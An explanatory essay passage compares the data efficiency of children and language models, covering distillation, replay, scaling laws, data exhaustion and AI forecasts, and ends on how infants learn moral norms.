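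None of these rewards improved scores on standard grammar tests. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did, so the method can work, but real parents seldom give such clear feedback. The model may have learned to avoid sentences it was likely to get wrong without learning new rules. Still, these gains came from feedback in ordinary family conversations, not from a teacher that had read trillions of words.

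### Copying a better model

Demonstrations seem to help more than ratings. In Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, a student network and a teacher network each completed the same sentence after every three ordinary training steps. A third network scored both versions, and the student learned from the scores. On BabyLM text, the student's error on common words fell halfway to its final level after about 130 steps, compared with 870 without the teacher. It took about 400 steps when the student learned only from the teacher's demonstrations, and about 790 when it learned only from scores on its own attempts. The combined method's advantage shrank to a factor of 1.7 when Ma and colleagues averaged over stricter standards for knowing a word.

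Distillation gives the student model even more information. Ordinary training shows it only that "the cat climbed the" continues with "tree". A teacher model might give "tree" a probability of 0.5, "fence" 0.2 and "curtains" 0.1. A student trained to match these probabilities learns about three possible words from one example.

Learning from a teacher model can help even if the teacher has no extra data. For the first BabyLM round in 2023, Inar Timiryasov and Jean-Loup Tastet trained two teachers on the same 10 million words and distilled them into a smaller student, which outperformed both. The gains can be larger when the teacher has learned more. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 answers, most of them written with the help of its much larger R1 model. The student solved 73% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the same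 model trained by trial and error solved 47%.

In such cases, the student also benefits from the data its teacher was trained on. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. The competition counts the words a teacher writes towards the student's limit, but not the words the teacher was trained on. Choshen and colleagues specify an exception for distillation, where the student copies the teacher's probabilities and the teacher's training words count too. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the teacher had trained for 100,000 steps before the student began, and the scoring network was a version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

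The people who teach children have also learned from data. At Frank's average rate, a 30-year-old parent has heard about 200 million words. Adding the words heard by two such parents to the 34 million heard by a five-year-old gives roughly 440 million. DeepSeek's latest model still trained on 55,000 times as much.

We can leave out the teacher's data, for children and machines alike, if we want to know how much a new learner needs once good teachers exist, but we have to include it if we want to know how much data it takes to produce a capable model in the first place. A developer can also use one teacher for many students. If a teacher trained on 11 trillion words taught a million students, each student's share of that data would be only 11 million words. But somebody still has to train the first teacher, and Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that training a teacher just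 to teach a single student is usually a worse use of computation than training the student directly.

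## How much comes from going over the same experience again?

A learner with no teacher and no new data can still go over the old data, which is called replay. A sleeping rat's brain repeats patterns of activity from earlier in the day, and a training program can feed a network the same text several times. In language models, replay and related methods can substitute for having roughly 4 to 16 times as much text, but they need much more computation. It is much less certain that replay explains why children need so little data.

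### Nearly three years of home recordings

A Princeton team led by Uri Hasson tried to record nearly everything that happened around 17 infants at home (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). The team put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes and ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day. The typical home took part for 944 days. Counting each device separately, the team collected 1.18 million hours of recordings. Families could delete anything they wanted, and they removed 297 hours.

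Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, then trained a separate network on the speech around each of eight of these children, between 6 and 27 million words per child. The networks started with random weights and learned from sound alone, without text, a list of speech sounds or any marks between words. Each simulated day went as follows:

1. The network receives that day's speech, in the order in which the family spoke.
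2. An encoder cuts the sound into steps of 20 milliseconds and assigns each step to one of 512 groups of similar sounds. The program hides 80% of the input, and the encoder learns by predicting which groups the hidden steps belong to.
3. A predictor takes the resulting string of units and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does with tokens.
4. At the end of the day, the program picks speech from earlier days at random, favouring recent ones, and trains the network on that as well.

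Including older days in the replay helps keep the network from forgetting them. In a typical run, the network went through 24 hours of replayed speech for every hour of new speech, or 25 exposures in all.

The simulated infant hears two hours of speech a day at first, rising to eight hours by 14 months. At the median family's rate of about 3,500 words an hour, eight hours a day is about 845,000 words a month, one and a half times Frank's average.

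The main example is a child whom the paper calls Coral. After about 15 months, her network had units that picked out 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. The exception, the sound in the middle of "measure", was too rare in the recordings. By 24 months, it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist, at about the same pace as Coral, and thousands of other words. Across all eight children, network and child reached the same stages of vocabulary growth within 22 days of each other on average.

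When Coral's network received only 10% of each day's speech, it learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the speech. Replay mattered as much as the amount of speech. The network learned few words from one to five exposures to the same speech. It needed about 25 to 30, and further replay added little.

The study appeared in *Science* in November 2026. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian news report on that version, gives the same number of children, the same 20-millisecond steps and the same conclusions about replay and the amount of speech. It doesn't give the counts of words, speech sounds or exposures, so those figures come from the March 2026 preprint.

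### How close is the match?

The close match in timing is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted three settings to each child. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the network updated its weights. They set the predictor to start learning faster around the age when the child knew half the checklist. They also picked whichever number of exposures (25, 30, 35 or 40) gave the best match. With these settings, the networks could be expected to reach half the checklist at about the right age. The networks only partly matched the steepness of the children's learning curves, which the researchers didn't fit directly. A stronger test would choose the settings using seven children and then predict the eighth child's learning.

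The schedule also partly built in the speeding up, so the networks can't explain the acceleration Frank found in children. The children's curves are partly estimates. Parents' reports of which words their children understood stopped at 16 months, and Raviv and colleagues used a formula to extend the curves beyond that age.

"Learned" means different things for the child and the network, too. Coral's parents reported the words she understood. A word counted as learned by the network once it had confidently predicted the word's sounds on 15 occasions, in speech from weeks it had not yet trained on. The network never saw a spoon, so it could meet this standard for "spoon" without linking the word to the object. The standard for speech sounds was also lenient, since a sound counted as learned once reliable units covered 30% of its occurrences.

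The networks were trained on clearer speech than a child hears. The home recordings were full of echoes and background noise, so the researchers transcribed the speech automatically and had another program read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, one of them resembling the mother's. This removed overlapping talk and the original tone of voice, as well as the pictures, gestures and responses that might have helped.

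The results with less speech suggest that a child learns more efficiently than these networks. Ten per cent of eight hours is about 2,800 words a day, or 84,000 a month. That is only slightly less than Frank's lower figure of 100,000 a month for children who grow up with little talk, and those children do learn to speak. The network learned nothing on the checklist. But some of this may be an artefact, because the encoder needs around 100,000 updates before its units settle, and a network with a tenth of the speech gets a tenth of the updates if the other settings stay the same. A network with less replay also gets fewer updates. So the experiments show that these networks need many updates, and replay is one way to get them.

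### Replay in sleep

The biological evidence for replay comes mainly from rats. Each place in a maze activates its own set of cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Albert Lee and Wilson later found that the cells also fired in the same order, about 20 times as fast. Replay seems to help rats learn. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used small electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and the rats took longer to learn where the food was.

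Nobody can record individual hippocampal cells in healthy infants, so the evidence for replay in infants is indirect. In 2006, Rebecca Gómez and colleagues played 15-month-olds an invented language in which the first word of each phrase predicted the third. Infants who napped afterwards recognised the pattern even in phrases with different words, while those who stayed awake recognised only the phrases they had heard. In 2015, Manuela Friedrich and colleagues similarly reported that after a nap, infants' brain responses showed they had extended a new name to other objects of the same kind. Sleep evidently helps infants generalise, though these experiments don't show whether the brain was replaying the words.

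Toddlers seem unlikely to replay their experience as many times as the networks do. To go over eight hours of speech 24 times in a 12-hour night, a toddler would have to replay it at 16 times normal speed without a break. Rats' replay is fast enough, but it comes in bursts of around a tenth of a second, separated by long gaps. If such bursts filled 5% of the night and ran at 20 times normal speed, the toddler could replay 12 hours of experience, enough to go over the day's speech once or twice. This is a rough estimate based on rats, and a brain may learn more from each repetition. But if children need only one or two repetitions where a network needs 24, the network's extra repetitions reflect its inefficiency, and replay doesn't explain the child's success.

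### Reading the same text again

Each training step shifts a network's weights only slightly, so one pass over a text leaves a lot unlearned. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 language models to find out what further passes are worth. If a network goes over its text *r* more times after the first pass, the text is worth this many times as much as a single pass:

value = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − exp(−r / 15.4))

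| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 7.8 times |
| 25 | 13 times |
| 40 | 15 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

For up to about four passes, repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. After that, each pass adds less but takes as much computation as the first. Twenty-five passes take 25 times the computation of one pass, and help as much as one pass over 13 times as much text.

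Even that is optimistic for a large network with little text, which eventually memorises its training data and gets worse at predicting anything else. Methods that discourage this are called regularisation. One of them, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps increasing it. Patterns that recur throughout the text increase weights more consistently than the wording of a single sentence does.

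Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked in 2025 how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. They found that larger networks kept improving instead of memorising when weight decay was about 30 times stronger than usual, which was the best setting. They gained more by using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If ten networks make independent mistakes, averaging cuts the variance of those mistakes to a tenth, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the networks share.

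Together, these methods needed about a fifth as much text as the usual approach to reach the same error. That figure extrapolates to networks and ensembles of unlimited size, so nobody could achieve the full saving in practice. Most of the gain doesn't require running a huge model, though. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble into a single network one-eighth its size and kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. The developer still has to train the whole ensemble first.

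In early 2026, a company called Q Labs took this further with a contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, that lets entrants use unlimited computation but only 100 million tokens of text. That is about 75 million words, or what an average child has heard by the age of 11. Within weeks, an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total matched a standard model trained on ten times as much text. The contest measures how well a model predicts ordinary web text, which is a narrower skill than most of what an 11-year-old can do.

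What the network has to predict also affects how much it gains from repetition. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that for diffusion models, which restore blanked-out words, repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for up to 100 passes. This is probably because the blanks change on each pass, as in GPT-BERT. But diffusion models need much more computation before they overtake ordinary models.

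### Rewriting a fixed collection

People often retell a story in other words instead of repeating it exactly. Zitong Yang and colleagues did something similar with training text in 2025, using a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining:

1. A program searches a fixed collection for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as an encyclopedia entry about the ibex and a blog post about seeing one in the Alps.
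2. A language model trains on these pairs until it can write a plausible second document when given the first.
3. The model does this for documents throughout the collection, and its output joins the original text for the main round of training.

Ordinary training treats the encyclopedia entry and the blog post as unrelated. The pairs let the model learn what documents on one subject have in common, and that knowledge comes from the collection itself, not from a larger teacher model. (The program that finds the pairs was a partial exception, since it relied on a network trained elsewhere.)

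Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 and 6 billion weights, on up to a trillion tokens including repeats and rewrites. The method worked better than repeating the original text. At best, it improved question answering about 60% as much as using 20 times as much real text did. If each doubling of the text raises scores by the same amount, that is worth about six times as much text, because 20 to the power of 0.6 is roughly 6. But the developer also has to pay for the search, for training the writer and for generating hundreds of billions of tokens.

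Rewriting can't add facts that are missing from the collection. If no document gives the ibex's weight, any weight that appears in a rewrite is a guess. This limit matters more for factual knowledge than for reasoning and grammar, and it also applies to children's retellings.

### Practising inside a learned model

An agent can reuse its experience more flexibly by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. It can then practise inside the model. The agent picks an action, the model predicts the next scene and the reward, and the agent picks again, much as a person might play out a game of chess in their head. Unlike simple replay, this lets the agent try moves that never occurred in its real experience.

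EfficientZero V2, a 2024 Atari-playing system, uses its world model in two ways. Before each move, it tries out several moves in the model and concentrates on the promising ones. It also goes back to old games and uses its improved model to work out what it should have done. After about two hours of play on each game, its median score was 1.3 times the human benchmark and its mean was 2.4 times, though a few very high scores raised the mean. DQN, the DeepMind program that made Atari games a standard test in 2015, trained on about 38 days of play per game, nearly 500 times as much. DQN also replayed stored experience, so most of the improvement since then must come from other things, including planning.

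Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to play the building game Minecraft without playing the real game. It trained its world model on 2,500 hours of video of people playing, with a record of their mouse movements and key presses, and then practised entirely inside that model. It was the first agent to learn from recordings alone how to find diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 actions in a row. An earlier OpenAI system that learned by imitating players used about 100 times as much data and did worse. Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video came with the record of mouse movements and key presses.

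Dreamer 4 still found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, while an experienced player can often find one in about 20 minutes. The people in the videos also already knew how to play, so the agent didn't have to discover that diamonds are worth looking for. An agent that practises in a model also learns the model's mistakes. For example, it will dig in sand if the model wrongly predicts that doing so produces diamonds.

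Even with a good world model, a machine may still need more real experience than a person does. Waymo practises billions of simulated miles inside such a model, but its cars have also driven more than 200 million real miles without a driver, far more than a teenager needs to learn to drive.

### Does replay explain the child's advantage?

Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful when data are scarce and computation is plentiful, but he thinks they are somewhat irrelevant to comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, which played some 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 games on a real board and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million games as an important fact about how the program learns.

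He also points out that replay takes up people's time. Someone who is remembering yesterday or playing chess in her head notices little of what is in front of her, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. A person's waking hours are limited, but a developer can buy more computers and replay a dataset 25 times without losing any of it. When another commenter suggested that people might run unconscious simulations far faster than real life, Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible.

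The objection applies well to waking thought but less well to sleep, when a child would take in very little anyway and replay may run faster than the original experience. Even so, the estimate above allows only one or two repetitions a night.

Replay would also leave most of the data gap unexplained even if children did far more of it. If replay made each word worth 16 times as much, the most Muennighoff's formula allows, the gap would fall from 710,000-fold to about 43,000-fold. Many BabyLM models already make repeated passes over their training data, and they still learn less about how to use language than a five-year-old does.

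Some children also learn to speak without a normal hippocampus. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered hippocampal damage early in life, one at birth. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three went to ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were average or a little below. Each still had about half of the hippocampus, so some replay may have survived. Other parts of the brain can also replay activity.

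## What does this imply for forecasts of how much data AI will need?

Replay reduces the data needed by using more computation. Developers could instead use that computation to train a larger network, since larger networks learn more from each word. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that leading language models have roughly 5 trillion weights. The standard scaling law suggests that making models as large as a brain would not close the data gap by itself, because even an infinitely large network would still need about a seventh of the data.

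### What a larger network would save

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is a model's average error per token on new text, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. The other letters are constants.

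*E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra error from having a limited number of weights, and it shrinks by about 21% each time that number doubles. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra error from having limited text, and it shrinks by about 22% each time the number of tokens doubles.

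Those percentages use corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives an error of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The first term, *E*, makes up most of the error, and the other two are nearly equal.

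We can use the formula to work out how much data an infinitely large network would save:

1. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, 1% more weights therefore means about 1% fewer tokens.
2. That trade lowers the size term by *a* per cent of itself and raises the data term by *b* per cent of itself. At the best split, the two changes cancel, so the size term is b/a times the data term.
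3. Now make the network infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value without raising the total error.
4. The data term grows by that much when the number of tokens falls by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original exponents (a = 0.3392, b = 0.2849), the factor is 8.5. With the corrected ones (a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658), it is 7.1. A network 20 times larger, which is the ratio of the brain's size to Patel's figure, would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of four. Patel makes the same argument with a factor of about ten and concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve.

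The factor is larger for models that are small relative to the amount of text they trained on. Developers often make such models because they are cheaper to run. Llama-3 8B has 8 billion weights but trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large network could match it with about 90 billion tokens, which is about 170 times less text but still some 2,000 times as much language as a five-year-old has heard.

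### How far the formula reaches

An infinite network is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula becomes inaccurate when a network is very large or very small for its data. The formula adds the two terms, which assumes that the value of more text does not depend on the size of the network. The researchers got better predictions by raising this sum to a power below 1. In one test on models larger than any used for fitting, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

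The case for size still fails with this change. Raising the sum to a power affects neither the best split nor the sum that gives a certain error, so step 4 still holds. The exponents Videau and colleagues report, with and without the change, give savings of 2.6 to 14 times.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which studied training on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation, offers a more direct check. Its fitted curve gives an error of 3.47 for a well-regularised network with 1.4 billion weights and 3.43 for an infinitely large one, so the smaller network already gets almost all the benefit of size. But the largest network in the study had only seven weights per token. If we crudely count each connection in the brain as one weight, a five-year-old has about two million per token of speech, a ratio far beyond that of any network trained so far.

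A more important limit is that the constants describe only one way of training, in which a standard network predicts the next token of web text. A different method could have different constants, and small changes in the exponents can greatly change how much data is needed. If a new method raised *b* from 0.37 to 0.5 and left *B* alone, it could match Chinchilla's data term with 770 million tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, about 1,800 times less. No one knows how to do this, and *B* would probably change too, but the formula can't rule it out.

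In *More learning, less data*, Gu argues that human learning proves there is a method for learning from less data, whether it involves a better learning algorithm, training objective or network design. That seems right if we count what evolution supplied as part of the method.

### Can the savings be combined?

The table starts from 710,000, the central estimate of the data gap at age five, and applies one saving at a time. All of these figures come from experiments much smaller than DeepSeek's training run, and several are extrapolations.

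| Method | Data saving | Gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited passes over the same text | 16 times | 43,000 |
| An infinitely large network | 7 times | 100,000 |
| Rewriting the text | 6 times | 120,000 |
| Strong regularisation with unlimited ensembles | 5 times | 140,000 |
| Warm-up on cellular automata | 1.6 times | 440,000 |
| Hiding some input words, on top of strong regularisation | 1.3 times | 550,000 |

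It is wrong to multiply the six savings together. Doing so gives a combined saving of about 7,000-fold, which would leave only a 100-fold gap and make the problem look nearly solved.

Multiplying the estimated savings together counts some of them twice. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimate already assumes infinitely large networks, so we can't multiply it by another factor of seven for using larger networks.

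Different methods can also fix the same weakness. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using networks of 257 million weights trained on 100 million tokens. An ordinary network had an error of 3.88. A diffusion model reached 3.60, and an ordinary network with strong weight decay reached 3.42. If the two gains had added up, a diffusion model with strong weight decay would have reached about 3.14. It scored 3.48, slightly worse than weight decay alone, although the way researchers score diffusion models can overstate their error. Both methods mainly stop the network from memorising its text, so using one leaves less for the other to improve.

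This is why the figure in the last row of the table is so small. Xu and colleagues also tried hiding words, as diffusion training does, from ordinary networks that already had strong weight decay. They estimated that this helped as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

Some savings combine. Kim and colleagues saved more data by using large networks and ensembles together than by using either alone, and a later method in the same setting as the NanoGPT Slowrun contest cut the data needed by a factor of about 13 in total. If that held at full scale, the gap would still be a factor of about 55,000. Savings can be larger on a single subject. When Kim and colleagues further trained a pretrained model on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with 73 billion.

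Good priors are the only thing that has cut the data needed by a factor of a thousand or more, as EMPA's handwritten theory did on simple video games. Nobody has found a prior that does this for language, but we also don't know how little text a determined developer would need to match a five-year-old's language ability.

### Is a breakthrough missing?

People draw different conclusions about the future from the same gap. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, believes the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. He thinks it is fairly simple because its design has to fit in the genome, and because the same kind of brain learned farming, science and rocketry without being redesigned for any of them. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a system built on this algorithm will.

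In his view, the change would be sudden. He guesses it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, whereas in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, AI systems do millions of person-years of work to make the same progress. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system, and that it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and governments that monitor only large data centres would miss most of them.

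The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple, profitable ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. That is possible, but his estimate of the computation needed is harder to accept on the evidence from children. That estimate rests mainly on his views about what the brain computes, and a learner can need little data but do a lot of computation on it, as happens with every large general saving in the table.

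Other people therefore think the gap has several causes, and that most of it comes from children's better priors, the brain's size, and its use of a model of the world to plan and practise. Developers could add much of this to existing systems, but doing so would usually take more computation. If this view is right, training an AI as capable as a person would take more computing power than training today's largest models, so controls on large data centres would keep working. Supporters add that developers have never tried very hard to use less text, because getting more was cheaper.

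This fits the experiments on games better than those on language. Model size and replay have measured limits, and the priors that helped most were narrow. The remaining advantages, combined, might let a machine learn language as efficiently as a child does, but nobody has shown this.

Patel agrees with Byrnes that the gap is real and that larger models won't close it, but doubts that it matters much commercially. It would be hopeless to train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can train a model that way once and then use it in billions of conversations.

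Suppose it costs $10 million to collect the data and train a model for some task. Each use of the model costs $1, and a person would charge $50. The company saves $49 per use, so it recovers its investment after about 204,000 uses. Routine programming might reach that number in an afternoon, but a task that comes up 500 times a year worldwide would take four centuries. On this account, which jobs are worth automating depends on the gap in data efficiency. Patel expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

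As evidence that data drives progress, Patel points out that open models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can collect training data by querying a model, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. The short lag is suggestive, but rivals also hire each other's staff and read the same papers, so they could learn the tricks by those routes.

A fourth group takes the gap as a sign that human-level AI is far off. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a post on a Wellesley College website, argues that a general intelligence would learn more efficiently than language models do, and notes that the author's four-month-old will not need to collect text from Wikipedia to learn to speak. Yarrow Bouchard, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists data efficiency as one of six basic problems on which language models have made no progress. One example of poor data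 efficiency is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which needed 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of play, before it began practising against itself. Bouchard considers human-level AI very unlikely within five to ten years, and its arrival impossible to predict beyond that.

Such examples show that some training methods need far more experience than people do. But the claim of no progress has not held up, because agents built on language models now work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most people. Bouchard's argument also assumes that a system must learn as efficiently as a person before it can do most of what people do. A company that can afford a million examples may not need its system to learn that efficiently.

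### When the text runs out

Developers can compensate for inefficient learning with more text only until they run out of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion figure excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the rest several times, so we can't multiply it again to account for repetition.

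Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are about a tenth of the central estimate, or a third of the low estimate. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so some companies may already be close to the limit.

A simple projection gives similar dates. If developers doubled their training text every year from DeepSeek's total in April 2026, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in late 2027, 300 trillion in mid-2029 and 1,000 trillion in 2031. New writing would hardly delay the limit, because web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining has been growing fourfold annually, according to figures cited by Kim and colleagues. The fivefold saving in data they estimate would postpone the limit by a little over two years if the yearly doubling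 continued.

Running out of public text would not stop AI progress, because developers already use private data, text written by models and reinforcement learning. But the limited supply of public text makes methods like those in the table more valuable. Until recently, developers had little reason to use a method that halved the data needed but doubled the computation.

### How much do AI timelines depend on data?

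In many forecasts, AI automates AI research first and most other work later. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines how a shortage of data would affect three stages of this process: AI catches up with human AI researchers, then improves its own software very quickly inside data centres, and finally learns jobs across the economy.

In the first stage, a shortage of data could cause a significant delay. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but much less material showing how an experienced researcher chooses a promising experiment. If skills learned in one kind of task transfer poorly to others, companies may have to build training data for each part of a researcher's job.

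The second stage depends less on the amount of data, because researchers can reuse the same text in thousands of experiments. Forecasts for this stage usually extrapolate the rate at which better software has reduced the cost of training. Forethought warns that much of this improvement may have come from better data, which will be harder to produce once models surpass the human experts who supply it. AI would also have less training data about its own inventions than about older methods. Today's models can reason about the Transformer, the standard design for language models, partly because people have written millions of pages about it, and nobody will have written any about a design that an AI has just invented. Forethought expects these problems to slow the second stage by less than a factor of two.

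Data efficiency matters most in the third stage, but Forethought assumes that by then AI researchers will have found a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. A thousand people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience. In competitive industries, it might learn most of the work within a year.

Forethought mainly argues that learning methods transfer to new areas much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. This shows that a method can work in a new area, but not that it will need equally little data there. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator for each game, so it could play as many rounds as it needed. McCoy and Griffiths' prior helped a great deal with invented languages but hardly at all with real English.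 Developers would have an advantage over evolution because they could test a new method on many kinds of task before relying on it, but they would still have to find one that passes those tests.

A forecast that AI will soon automate AI research could be right even if machines don't learn as efficiently as children. But for most other jobs to follow within a year or two, machines would need to learn that efficiently, unless companies could first collect enormous amounts of data for each job.

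### Where a shortage of data hurts most

Robots need data about movement and touch, which companies can't copy from the web and usually have to record in real time. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but as of mid-2026 this was not enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. A robot or car that can't rely on a data centre also has to run a fairly small network, which under the scaling law needs more data than a larger one to reach the same error.

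Many languages have little written text, though a child learning one of them needs no more speech than a child learning English. Suppose a language has 200 million tokens of text in total. If the methods of Kim and colleagues worked as well for it as they did for English, that text would be worth about a billion tokens, or 1/32,000 of what DeepSeek used. Models can transfer much of what they learn from other languages, which helps with facts and reasoning but less with the language's own vocabulary and idioms.

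Some knowledge exists only inside one company, or is known only to the one person who does a certain job. An AI would have to learn it by watching that person, as an apprentice does. Companies may also refuse to share their records, since an AI trained on them could help competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive agreements could solve this, although each AI would then learn from one company's data instead of a whole industry's.

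Work that a program can't check may be the most important case. A model can attempt a programming task a thousand times while a computer tests each attempt at almost no cost. No program can test whether a legal strategy was wise or a research question was worth a year's work, and the real outcome may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Experts have to judge the attempts, so each example is expensive. AI research also involves choosing good research questions, so a shortage of these examples could delay the progress predicted even by the forecasts that depend least on data efficiency.

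## How do children pick up norms and values from few examples?

No program can check whether a remark was cruel, and parents teach children little about such things directly. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research showing that parents seldom explain moral rules to young children, and that when they do teach one, they mostly say "no!" or "don't!". Yet many three-year-olds correct a puppet that plays a game wrongly, and say that hitting would be bad even if the teacher allowed it. As with language, explanations differ on how much of this knowledge is inborn, how much children infer from a few examples, and how much they adopt from other people.

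### Do babies prefer helpers?

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. When the babies could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Other babies mostly chose the helper over a neutral shape, and the neutral shape over the hinderer. In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, Hamlin later argued that such results support the idea of an innate moral core that stays largely intact throughout life and constrains what people learn from experience.

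*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, by Damian Scarf and colleagues, offered a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may have liked the shape that went with the bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the result depended on the direction of the climber's gaze. If its eyes didn't point up the hill, babies might not realise that it wanted to reach the top.

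Other laboratories had trouble replicating the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. They tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, and exactly half chose the helper.

The largest test is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, in which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues combined the work of 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and 567 of them gave usable results. The helper was chosen by 49.3% of the infants who saw a climber helped or hindered, while 55.9% of those who saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure was reliably different from 50%. About 300 infants saw the version with the climber, so the margin of error was about 6 percentage points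 either way, and a preference anywhere near the 93% reported in 2007 would have been obvious.

Part of the claim may still be true, because researchers have also tested it with other scenes. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) found that babies looked more at a puppet that returned a dropped ball than at one that took it away. They also cite analyses of all the published experiments. Babies still prefer helpers overall in these analyses, even when the failed replications are included, though such analyses can overstate an effect because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When a puppet acted out of character one time in five, the babies no longer reliably favoured the more helpful one, and real parents and siblings are much less consistent than that.

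The evidence therefore supports at most a weak liking for helpers in some situations. This liking may not be inborn, since an 11-month-old has had plenty of time to learn that some people hand things back. It also wouldn't be enough for a child to work out which of the hundreds of things people do are forbidden.

### Inferring a rule from a few scoldings

Most people think they should keep their own promises, but few feel obliged to stop everyone else from breaking theirs. Some philosophers think this distinction between doing and allowing comes from an innate moral grammar, like the one Chomsky proposed for language. Shaun Nichols, a philosopher at Cornell, thinks children could infer it from the examples they get. Adults nearly always tell children off for something they did, and hardly ever for something they let happen. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues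 explain this inference by the size principle, which also makes multiples of ten a better guess than even numbers after the examples 10, 40 and 70.

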